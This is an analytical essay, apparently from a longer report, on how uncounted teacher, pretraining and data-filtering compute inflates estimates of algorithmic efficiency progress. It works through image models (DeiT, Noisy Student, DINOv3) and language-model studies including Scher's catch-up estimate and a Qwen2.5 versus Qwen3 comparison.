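For a 2020 model trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the data term s(D) is 0.87, so no amount of compute would take the model above 87%. With 300 million images, the limit rises to about 91%. A fit without the data term would have to attribute this difference to compute or to algorithms.

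Erdil and Besiroglu split the gain from one model to another among the year, the compute and the number of images. They change these one at a time, in every possible order, and average each one's effect across the orders. These averages are called Shapley values.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
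| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |

Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of progress in image recognition to algorithms, 45% to compute and 10% to data. The data share is nearly twice as large when the comparison starts from ResNet-50. AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on the same images, so data explains none of the progress between them, and including those early years lowers its share.

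### What the data term misses

The data term counts the images in a model's own training set, so it omits images used only to train the teacher. In *ProgResViT* (2026), a student trained on ImageNet for 300 passes reaches 82.2% without a teacher and 83.8% with one. The teacher was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection. An analyst would enter 1.28 million images for both versions of the student, so the formula would attribute the extra 1.6 points to something other than data.

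The teacher's compute is missing too. The *ProgResViT* student uses about 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per training image. Its teacher processes a larger version of each image, which takes a model of that type with 86 million parameters about 10¹¹ FLOP. Running the teacher alone therefore raises the total to about 3.6 times the direct compute.

A count of images also doesn't show where the labels came from. People wrote the hashtags used as labels for ResNeXt-101 WSL, which took no training compute, but in other cases a model may have to label the images. An analyst then has to decide whether to count machine-labelled images as part of the training set. Erdil and Besiroglu don't say how they handled these images.

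Their appendix doesn't mention pretraining or teachers either. It gives the two usual ways to estimate a model's compute, counting operations and calculating from chip time. Both cover a single training run, so it is unclear whether the estimate for a model pretrained on outside images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet should include both runs.

The results suggest that the compute estimate for BiT-L, at least, includes pretraining. Working backwards from its Shapley values and the fitted coefficients gives roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, about 50,000 times AlexNet's compute and far too much for fine-tuning on ImageNet. Leaving out pretraining would greatly understate a model's compute. For the largest model in *DINOv2* (2023), a family of image models from Meta, pretraining took 22,000 GPU-hours and fine-tuning on ImageNet took 1,000. Neither method would count teachers' compute, however.

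### Three families of students

The table shows recalculated compute for one larger and one smaller student model from each of three papers. The totals could be off by a factor of two or three, mostly because they rely on assumptions about hardware or training set-up.

| Model | Direct compute (FLOP) | Teacher scoring | Teacher training | Total ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 |
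| DeiT-S | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | 7.3 |
| Noisy Student, EfficientNet-L2 | 3.8 × 10²² | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 4.0 × 10²² | 2.0 |
| Noisy Student, EfficientNet-B5 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 7.7 × 10²² | 230 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 8.3 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²³ | 23 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 5.8 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²³ | 320 |

A student model sets a false efficiency record only if it looks more efficient than models trained without a teacher when only direct compute is counted, and loses that advantage when all compute is counted. A large multiple of total to direct compute isn't enough by itself.

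### DeiT and its convolutional teacher

Vision transformers cut an image into small square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The first ones needed hundreds of millions of images to do well. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained one, DeiT, on ImageNet alone. They also trained it with a teacher, a convolutional network, which is an older design that slides small filters across the image. With the teacher, DeiT learns from the true label and the teacher's top prediction, weighted equally.

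DeiT-B has 86 million parameters and sees 198 tokens per image. Its 300 training passes process 384 million images in total, so training takes 6 × 86 million × 198 × 384 million, or 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Touvron and colleagues report that training the teacher, RegNetY-16GF, takes 20% longer than training DeiT-B, which the table treats as 20% more compute. Scoring images with the teacher takes a third as much compute as training it. The teacher must score each image again on every pass, because each pass crops and distorts the image differently, and the right label may change if the crop removes the object.

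The teacher raises DeiT-B's accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4%. No amount of extra training would replace the teacher, at least with this design and recipe, because the undistilled model stops improving after about 400 passes through the data. The distilled model reaches 84.2% after 1,000 passes.

DeiT-B's teacher is itself a classifier trained from scratch, with 82.9% accuracy. DeiT-B is half a percentage point more accurate and uses 17% less direct compute. With the omitted compute included, however, it uses 2.2 times as much as its teacher. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted formula, a half-point gain at this level of accuracy is equivalent to a little more than doubling compute. DeiT-B's advantage therefore roughly disappears, although the formula's coefficients are too uncertain to give an exact figure.

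Omitting the teacher's compute is more clearly misleading for the smaller student, DeiT-S. With a teacher, DeiT-S reaches 81.2% accuracy, close to the 81.8% that DeiT-B reaches without one, and uses a quarter of DeiT-B's direct compute. When the teacher's compute is included, DeiT-S uses nearly twice as much as DeiT-B.

A developer who had to train the teacher too could have chosen a smaller one. RegNetY-4GF uses about a quarter of the larger teacher's compute per image and is only 80.0% accurate, yet Touvron and colleagues' student reached 82.7% with it, compared with 83.1% with the larger teacher in the same test. With the smaller teacher, total compute would be about 1.4 times the direct compute instead of 2.6 times. A second DeiT-B barely helped as a teacher (the student reached 81.9%), even though it was more accurate than RegNetY-4GF. Touvron and colleagues think the convolutional teachers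 pass on useful assumptions about images that a transformer lacks.

### Noisy Student and 300 million outside images

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, combined a teacher with outside images from Google's collection of 300 million, ignoring the collection's labels. A small classifier selected images that seemed to belong to ImageNet's categories. This left 81 million different images, or 130 million after some were duplicated to balance the categories. A teacher then gave each image a pseudo-label, a set of probabilities for the categories. A larger student learned from these pseudo-labels and the real ImageNet labels, while distorting the images and randomly disabling parts of the student's network made the task harder.

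An EfficientNet-B7 taught the first EfficientNet-L2, which taught a second, which taught a third. Accuracy rose from 85.0% for the B7 to 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% for the three L2s.

Xie and colleagues trained L2 for six days on 2,048 processor cores, with 14 pseudo-labelled images for every labelled one. At 30% of full speed, that run took about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP. The last round took almost twice as much because it used 28 pseudo-labelled images for every labelled one. The earlier rounds together took about as much as the last, so the final model's total is only about double its direct compute.

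Labelling the images took very little compute. Here the teacher is given clean images, so it can score each one once and store the result, while L2 trains on billions of distorted copies. Running the small filter over all 300 million images took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than training AlexNet. Most of the compute used on the outside images was in the student's training run, which an ordinary count already includes.

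The first L2 model has even less hidden compute. Its B7 teacher trained only on ImageNet and took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1% of the student's run. That round produced most of the improvement, so omitted teacher compute can't explain why the method works. The final L2 doesn't set a false efficiency record either, because it was the most accurate ImageNet model at the time and no older model had the same score to compare it with.

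The smaller models that the final L2 taught give a different result. One of them, EfficientNet-B5, reached 86.1% with about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP of its own. The best EfficientNet trained on ImageNet alone, an L2, reached 85.5% and would have needed about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the usual 350 passes. B5 therefore scores higher with a quarter of the ImageNet-only L2's direct compute, but uses about 60 times as much compute on the full count. Because both results come from the same paper, a fixed-score analysis of direct compute would record a fourfold gain with no time elapsed.

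The advantage depends on the student's size. EfficientNet-B4, also taught by L2, reached 85.3%, about the same as a B7 trained from scratch (85.0%). Judging by how fast the two models run, their direct compute was also about the same. The B4 trained for twice as many passes and saw three pseudo-labelled images for every labelled one, which offset the compute saved by its smaller size. The B4 takes much less compute to run than the B7, but there is almost no gain in training efficiency even before counting the teacher's compute.

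### DINOv3's small models

Hidden compute is much larger when a developer trains one huge model and distils it into a family of smaller models. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) describes a 6.7-billion-parameter vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. The model learns by producing consistent descriptions of different crops of the same image. With the model's weights frozen, a linear classifier trained on its output reaches 88% accuracy on ImageNet.

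Training ran for 1 million steps of 3.7 million tokens each, so the compute was at least 6 × 6.7 billion × 3.7 trillion, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This estimate leaves out the compute for a slowly updated copy of the model that supplies its training targets, and for some shorter later stages. The smaller models then trained for 1.25 million steps with the large model as a fixed teacher. The table assumes that they used batches of the same size and that the teacher saw only the two large crops of each image, not the eight small ones, as is usual with this method.

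ViT-S, with 21 million parameters, has the highest multiple in the table. Scoring alone took 60 times as much compute as the student's own training. ViT-L, with 300 million parameters, is the clearer example of a false efficiency record, because Siméoni and colleagues report that it performs close to the teacher on a variety of tasks. An analyst who counted only direct compute would conclude that ViT-L nearly matched the teacher with one-eighteenth of the compute. With the teacher's compute included, ViT-L took about 30% more than the teacher did.

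Siméoni and colleagues reduced the scoring compute by training several students at once. All the chips first share the teacher's work on a batch, and then separate groups of chips each update one student, so adding a student adds only the compute for its own training. The five vision transformers in the family have 1.2 billion parameters in total, and training them took about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, almost the same as one shared round of scoring. The teacher and all five students together took about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1.5 times as much as the teacher alone.

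Selecting the training images also took compute. Siméoni and colleagues started with 17 billion Instagram images, used a DINOv2 model to compute a numerical description of each one, then grouped similar images and drew a balanced sample of 1.7 billion. If they used the largest DINOv2 model, computing the descriptions took about 10²² FLOP, which is much less than the teacher's training but more than the direct compute of ViT-L. In a shorter test, a model trained on images selected in this and related ways scored 87.2% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for one trained on unselected images.

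Other developers now build on these models without repeating any of this work. *Dyna-DINO* (2026) distils a DINOv2 teacher into small students on ImageNet in 300 to 400 GPU-hours. Pretraining a model of the teacher's type reportedly took 22,000 GPU-hours, 55 to 73 times as many, though on different chips. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) fine-tunes open models to recognise British wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras. One run took 44 minutes and used 0.19 kWh of electricity, and one with a DINOv3 model took 91 minutes and used 0.39 kWh. Unlike many papers, it states that these figures exclude the original developers' pretraining.

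### How much the trend could change

A rough calculation bounds the error in the nine-month estimate. Compute that halves every nine months falls by a factor of about 10,000 in ten years, roughly the period that Erdil and Besiroglu cover. The calculation assumes that the models at the start used no upstream compute and that, for all those at the end, including upstream compute would multiply the counted compute by the same factor.

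| Hidden multiple at the end | Gain over ten years, full count | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000× | 9 months |
| 2.6, as for DeiT-B | 4,000× | 10 months |
| 230, as for EfficientNet-B5 | 45× | 22 months |

Even the last row falls within the published interval of 4 to 25 months. That row is also far too pessimistic, because many models from the end of that period had no teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu also excluded models found by architecture search, which should rule out every EfficientNet, including those trained with Noisy Student. The effect on their estimate is probably closer to a month than to a year.

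The same multiples would distort measured progress much more over a shorter period. At a nine-month halving time, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 in two years. If counting the omitted compute multiplied the newer models' total by 2.6, as it does for DeiT-B, the gain would be only 2.4 and the halving time would be 19 months. With EfficientNet-B5's multiple, the compute needed would have gone up.

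The halving time in the fitted formula also depends on the target accuracy. It is 7.7 months at 60%, 5.4 months at 84% and less than three weeks at 88%. The last figure probably reflects the limit that the data term sets, since the formula requires almost unlimited compute near that limit. At the time, the best models without additional training data scored about 87%, so a comparison at 88% includes only models that depend on outside images, often through a teacher or a checkpoint, and direct compute is least informative for those models.

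## How far does omitted compute inflate measured progress in language models?

Omitted upstream compute hardly affects the best-known estimate for language models, which is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months. It could inflate the faster rates that researchers have measured since 2023 much more, because those rates cover periods of a year or two in which developers of small models relied increasingly on teacher models and synthetic data. If a full count multiplied the newest models' compute by ten, a measured 16-fold gain in one year would fall to 1.6-fold.

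### The eight-month estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* covers 2012 to 2023. Its researchers collected results for 231 models on three standard test sets, two made from Wikipedia articles and one called Penn Treebank. They measured performance by cross-entropy, so a better model is one that predicts this text better. Their basic formula is

loss = A ÷ (N × e^(g × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(h × t))^β

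where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since the start. The rates g and h describe how fast better methods make each parameter and each token count for more. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two rates add up:

halving time in years = ln 2 ÷ (g + h)

The fitted constants, about 0.06 for g and 0.9 for h, give a little under nine months. The published median is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted held-out results best gave a median of 7.8 months.

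The estimate already deals with known teachers and pretrained checkpoints. It excludes every model known to have learned from a teacher, along with pruned models and models designed by automated search, because these scale differently from the rest, not because of missing compute. For fine-tuned models, D generally includes the pretraining data as well as the fine-tuning data. Under this rule, s1, the cheap reasoning model described earlier, would enter with about 18 trillion tokens instead of a few million.

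Models released before 2023 can have used little compute to write and filter their training text, because synthetic pretraining data was still new. Even if this compute had doubled the total for the newest models and added nothing to the oldest, counting it would lengthen the halving time over a ten-year period only from 8.4 months to about 9.

How the researchers count repeated data matters more. Their main estimate counts each dataset once, even if a model trained on it many times. When they counted every pass instead, the median was 3.5 months if they excluded models with an unknown number of passes, and 9.1 months if they assumed one pass for those models.

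### Gains that appear only at large scale

The eight-month trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the changes that produced it. They trained small language models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with improvements from other papers, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

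Most of the rest depends on how much compute a developer uses. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older network called the LSTM. In these experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, the identified changes produce a 3,360-fold gain. (Another version of the study gives the 6,900 figure mentioned earlier.) On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data.

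If a small model from 2023 appears thousands of times more efficient than one from 2012, changes to the algorithm probably explain less than a hundredfold of that gain. The rest may come from the newer model's data, checkpoint or teacher. However, the experiments behind this estimate measured loss on web text and don't cover later advances such as training models to reason.

### Six times a year without distilled models, five times with them

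After 2023, developers no longer judged models mainly by how well they predicted Wikipedia, so Ho and colleagues built a scale from benchmark scores. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks with the formula

benchmark score = s(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

where s is the S-shaped function used in the ImageNet formula above. This places an old model and a new one on the same scale even if nobody tested them on the same benchmarks. To estimate progress, they then assume that

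capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k is the amount of capability that more compute buys, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data.

They first estimate k from families whose members share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. Three families had enough data, namely Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each, and their average k is 0.168. With k fixed, they calculate b for every model and follow its rise among the most capable models of each date. It rises by 0.297 a year, so

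yearly gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This corresponds to a halving time of just under five months. The uncertainty is very large, because k comes from only twelve models. LLaMA 2 alone would give a gain of 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 alone would give 20 times a year. The full range is from 1 to 50 times a year.

That estimate leaves out distilled models. When Ho and colleagues include them in an appendix, and add Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as a fourth model family, the estimate is about 5 times a year. If distillation inflated measured progress, one might have expected the estimate to rise.

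Including distilled models didn't raise the estimate, mainly because the method follows the most capable models. A distilled model is usually a smaller and somewhat weaker version of a leading one, so it rarely sets a capability record, however little compute it used. The small drop from 6 to 5 isn't meaningful, because the published values with distilled models included, 0.1625 for k and 0.3 for the yearly rise in b, would again give about 6.

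Ho and colleagues also follow the models with the highest b at each date, where an efficient student should stand out. Including distilled models raised the resulting estimate from 8x to 9x a year when k came from LLaMA, and left it at 4x with LLaMA 2 and 30x with LLaMA 3.1. This is better evidence that the known distilled models don't account for the result.

Ho and colleagues never add a teacher's compute to any model, so neither version tests full counting. They either count only the compute of a student's final training run or leave the student out of the data. Under the formula, if a full count multiplies a model's compute by m, its b falls by k × ln m. For the student in the earlier example, whose teacher raised its total 24-fold, b falls by 0.53 units, or 1.8 years of progress at the measured rate. For a model whose total doubles, the drop equals less than five months of progress.

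The choice of method makes at least as much difference. Estimating k from all models at once, instead of from model families, gives a gain of 2.7 times a year among the most capable models. A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gives a gain of 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues also compared models directly within narrow bands of capability and found yearly gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. They consider this method unreliable and use it only as a check.

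### Catch-up at 16 to 60 times a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the direct comparison as its main method and includes distilled models. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, Scher then fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

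| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
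| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |

Three higher thresholds have only two models each, all from August and September 2025. The median over all twelve thresholds is a factor of 16 a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher's weighted average, which favors the better-supported thresholds and excludes the top three, is a factor of 57 a year, rounded to 60 in the title.

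The weighted average of 57 depends heavily on the threshold of 45, without which it falls to about 25. The line for that threshold starts with Grok 3, a very large model from xAI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with far less estimated compute about a week later, too short a time for training methods to improve that much. A critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another very large model, were driving the results. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, which makes the median the safer figure.

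Errors in the compute estimates also bias this method towards fast progress, as does leaving out teacher compute. The model with the least compute sets the record, so one estimate that is far too low can determine the slope. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200 times a year, until Scher found mistakes in the figures for two small models.

Other problems concern the scores. GPT-4 was the first model in the data to pass the four lowest thresholds, although weaker models without compute estimates had probably passed some of them earlier. The index includes tests of software tool use, which few developers trained their models for in 2023. Newer models may also do better because developers prepared them for these benchmarks, or because test questions had leaked into their training data. Reasoning models write much longer answers to reach their scores, and the comparison ignores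 the extra compute this takes.

Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier research into account, is a gain of 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Alongside this estimate, Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and gave an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic's forecast was similar, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

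That date has passed, but judging the forecast fairly requires scoring newer models on the 2025 version of the index, because Scher expected its mix of tests to change. Even a correct forecast would be little evidence about upstream compute, since a student trained with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would meet it even if training its teacher had taken a hundred times as much.

### A check with two Qwen models

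To check the result, Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, trained on 18 trillion tokens. Scher added 10% for training after pretraining and estimated the total compute at 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B has a mixture-of-experts design, so it sends each token through only about 3.3 billion of its 30 billion parameters. It trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP with the same 10% added. It scores higher than the older model with one-eleventh of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall by a factor of about 46 a year.

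However, Qwen3-30B-A3B had a teacher. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained its smaller models partly on the outputs of two larger teachers, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B. The first uses 22 billion parameters per token and took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, or 5.2 × 10²⁴ with the 10% allowance. The second has fewer parameters in total but took more compute, because it uses all 32 billion of them on every token.

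| What the totals include | Qwen2.5-72B (FLOP) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct compute | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²³ | 11× |
| A sixth of Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.2× |
| All of Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.4× |
| All of Qwen3-32B instead | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.0× |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B and older models that wrote data | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.7× |

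With all of the larger teacher's compute included, the gain is 1.4-fold, or about 1.5-fold without the allowance for that teacher. The rate falls from 46 times a year to less than 2. The second row divides the teacher's compute equally among the six smaller models that Alibaba distilled, which leaves a gain of about 5-fold. Alibaba also released the teacher as its best model, so one could reasonably assign the students an even smaller share.

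The last row goes one generation further back. Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of Qwen3's pretraining text, and Qwen2 models with 72 billion parameters to generate some of Qwen2.5's. The row assumes that the largest Qwen2.5 model generated some of Qwen3's text, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't specify. If so, the old model in the comparison is one of the new model's sources. Under a rule that counts all of a source's training compute toward every model that uses it, the new model's total can never be lower than the old one's, however much its developers improve training, so the rule can't measure progress between successive generations of the same family.

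Alibaba used distillation only after pretraining, so comparing the base models, the versions at the end of pretraining, leaves out the teacher. Scher found the two base models very close in capability, which would mean a gain of about 11-fold. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* makes a weaker claim, that a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts base model is comparable to an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with ten times as many active parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the comparable model is Qwen2.5-32B, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the gain is about fivefold.

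Nearly all of this smaller gain comes from the mixture-of-experts design. The ordinary Qwen3 base models roughly match Qwen2.5 models about twice their size, but they trained on twice as many tokens. Qwen3-32B took only 11% less compute than Qwen2.5-72B, and Qwen3-8B took 14% more than Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba also reports that, with the same data, its mixture-of-experts models match ordinary ones with five times as many active parameters, which is a real improvement in method. The rest of Scher's elevenfold gain probably comes from later training, in which the model learned to reason at length, partly from its teachers.

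Even the base models rely on upstream compute. A 72-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. If a model that size generated five trillion tokens for Qwen3, it used about as much compute as pretraining Qwen3-30B-A3B did. But all the Qwen3 models share this text, and a smaller model would have needed much less compute to generate it.

### Tenfold gaps without a teacher

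Models trained without a teacher can also differ greatly in efficiency. In a reply to Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a reader used HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, to compare three model families trained without distillation. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, reached the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute.

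The reader saw this as evidence of better algorithms at DeepMind, although Gopher's developers described no method that would obviously explain it. Byrnes thinks the data could explain it just as well. Gopher's training set had about 2.1 terabytes of text from books, roughly twenty times as much as the training set for the other two families, and far more news. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right, but a tenfold gap between two models doesn't prove that one had a hidden teacher. If the families had appeared in the opposite order, an analyst would have recorded a tenfold gain in two years, even though no upstream models were involved.

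The NanoGPT speedrun provides a cleaner measurement. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019, and the training text comes from a fixed dataset. Because the data can't change, the records reflect improvements in the model's design, the optimiser and the software. Nearly all the time saved since 2024 came from using fewer FLOP, and better use of the chips made training only about 1.1 times faster.

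If the contest's starting recipe represents the methods of 2019, training has become about 30 times more efficient in seven years. That is 1.6 times a year, which means the compute needed has halved about every 18 months. This figure may overstate general progress, since some of the winning tricks work only for this model size and this loss. But it comes from a very small model, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that large models gained more.

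Better data raises the estimate to about 300-fold, or 2.2 times a year. The original small GPT-2 model probably processed about 100 billion tokens, while a later copy matched its HellaSwag score with fewer than 10 billion tokens of newer web text. But by the calculation in the data section, a filter like FineWeb-Edu's takes about nine times as much compute as training a model this small. A developer who filtered text for this one model would lose the whole tenfold gain. The same problem affected the 2026 experiment with yearly recipes and datasets.

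Byrnes makes a similar comparison in dollars. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the largest GPT-2 in 2019. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that this breaks down into a factor of 6 from lower hardware costs, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware better, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed. If the guess is right, they reduced it 40-fold in seven years, a halving time of about 16 months.

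### Distillation and the falling cost of running models

Byrnes gives distillation a much larger role in making models cheaper to use than in making them cheaper to train. In a separate 2025 paper, *Price of Progress*, Gundlach and other researchers estimate that algorithmic improvements make it about three times cheaper each year to run a model of a given quality. Byrnes proposes that this is mainly because developers train ever better large models and distil them into small ones, so each year a smaller model reaches a given quality.

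Another reader objected that distillation should improve efficiency only once. When developers first adopt it, small models suddenly become much better than those trained without it. After that, each generation's small model should improve only as fast as its large one. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash presumably compares with Gemini 3 Pro in about the same way that Gemini 2.5 Flash compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

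Byrnes replies by holding the size of the student fixed. A 50-billion-parameter student should learn more from a newer, better version of Claude Opus than from an older one. A developer with the newer teacher could therefore make a 40-billion-parameter model that matches a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from the older teacher. The cost of running a model of that quality would keep falling even if the distillation method never changed. The reader accepts that this could happen, but would call much of it progress in data.

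Distillation keeps inflating measured training-compute efficiency only if upstream compute grows faster than direct compute. This happens when developers use ever larger teachers for students of the same size, as in Byrnes's example, though better algorithms could also improve the teacher without more compute. The capacity gap between teacher and student limits how much a larger teacher can help.

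Byrnes doesn't measure how much distillation contributes, and describes the essay as quickly written by a non-expert. The argument is plausible, but calling distillation the "main explanation" is still a guess. Whether the guess is right matters less for the compute needed to run a model than for the compute needed to train it. A distilled model does take less compute each time somebody uses it, but its low training compute may only mean that the developer used most of the compute earlier. Byrnes doesn't use distillation to explain the eight-month estimate, which is based on predicting text and excludes distilled models.

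### Teachers that developers don't disclose

Undisclosed distillation weakens the comparison between Ho and colleagues' two estimates. If some of the models they treat as undistilled had teachers, both estimates omit teacher compute, and the small difference between them doesn't show how much.

An undisclosed teacher could also help explain why GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with so much less compute. One reader of Scher's post suggested that OpenAI could not have made GPT-5 without first spending about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on GPT-4.5. If that is true, a full count would remove part of GPT-5's advantage over Grok 4, unless Grok 4 also had an undisclosed teacher. Outsiders cannot check either possibility from published information.

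Companies don't always let competitors use their models, and Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. A developer that trains on a rival's outputs without permission has an obvious reason not to mention it. This omission would be especially hard to correct for, because the analyst would need to know the teacher, its training compute and the amount of text it produced. Even Alibaba, which names its teachers, doesn't give the sizes of the models that wrote Qwen3's synthetic text.

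### How much each trend could change

The table shows the three main estimates corrected for two assumed amounts of hidden compute. The corrections assume that the oldest models in each comparison had no upstream compute, and that a full count would multiply the compute of the newest models by 2 or 10. The correction to Scher's estimates uses a period of one year, because most of the lines for scores of 25 and above cover a year or less.

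| Estimate | Period | Yearly gain as measured | Hidden multiple of 2 | Hidden multiple of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 10 years | 2.8× | 2.6× | 2.2× |
| Ho and colleagues, without distilled models | 2 years | 6× | 4.2× | 1.9× |
| Scher, median | 1 year | 16× | 8× | 1.6× |
| Scher, weighted average | 1 year | 57× | 29× | 5.7× |

A factor of 10 is far too high for the first row, whose models had no known teachers. It is also unlikely for the second row, which tracks the most capable models. Their teachers, if they had any, were probably of similar size, so a factor of 2 is more realistic. For small students, a factor of 10 is a reasonable guess. Counting the compute of Qwen3-30B-A3B's larger teacher, for example, multiplies the model's total by nearly 8.

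The last two rows probably overcorrect. Some of the record-holders may have had no teacher, and the earliest models in each comparison also used some synthetic or filtered data. A full count would also replace some of the distilled record-holders with models trained from scratch, which would recover part of the gain. Scher's corrected median therefore probably lies between the two columns, somewhere from 2 to 8 times a year. That range includes Ho and colleagues' corrected estimate, so much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies could come from compute that neither counts. Their different benchmarks, models and statistical methods could also explain it.

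## Should upstream compute count, and in full or in part?

A student's total should include the compute used to train its teacher when the question is how much compute it takes to reach a score from scratch. For a developer who already has the teacher, only the compute used to run it should be added. Anyone who sums the totals of many models has to divide each shared teacher's training compute among the models that learned from it, because otherwise the sum exceeds the compute developers actually used.

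### The argument for counting

Take a new small model that matches an old large one after learning from a teacher. The argument for adding the teacher's compute to the new model's total goes like this:

1. The new model would not have reached the score without its teacher.
2. The old model reached the same score without one.
3. A like-for-like comparison includes whatever compute each model needed to reach the score.
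4. The comparison must therefore include the teacher's compute.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that student models need their teacher models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two versions of an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, one trained on short worked answers and the other on data derived from the reasoning model R1. The R1 data raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 74.6% to 83.2%, and on programming problems from 31.1% to 37.4%.

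But the experiment tested only one alternative to the R1 data. With more training, reinforcement learning or solutions written by people, the other version might also have reached 83.2%. Using the teacher would then have saved only the compute needed for that other method, which could be much less than the compute used to train the teacher. The need for a teacher justifies adding some compute to the student's total, but it doesn't show how much. The full amount is easiest to defend when nobody knows another method, as with the DeiT image classifier, which stopped improving without a teacher however long it trained. Even there, a smaller teacher would have done nearly as well.

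AlexNet and early language models had no teacher, but when the older model in a comparison is only a year or two old, it often did. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, learned partly from text that Qwen2 models had written. An analyst who added upstream compute to its successor but not to Qwen2.5-72B itself would understate progress.

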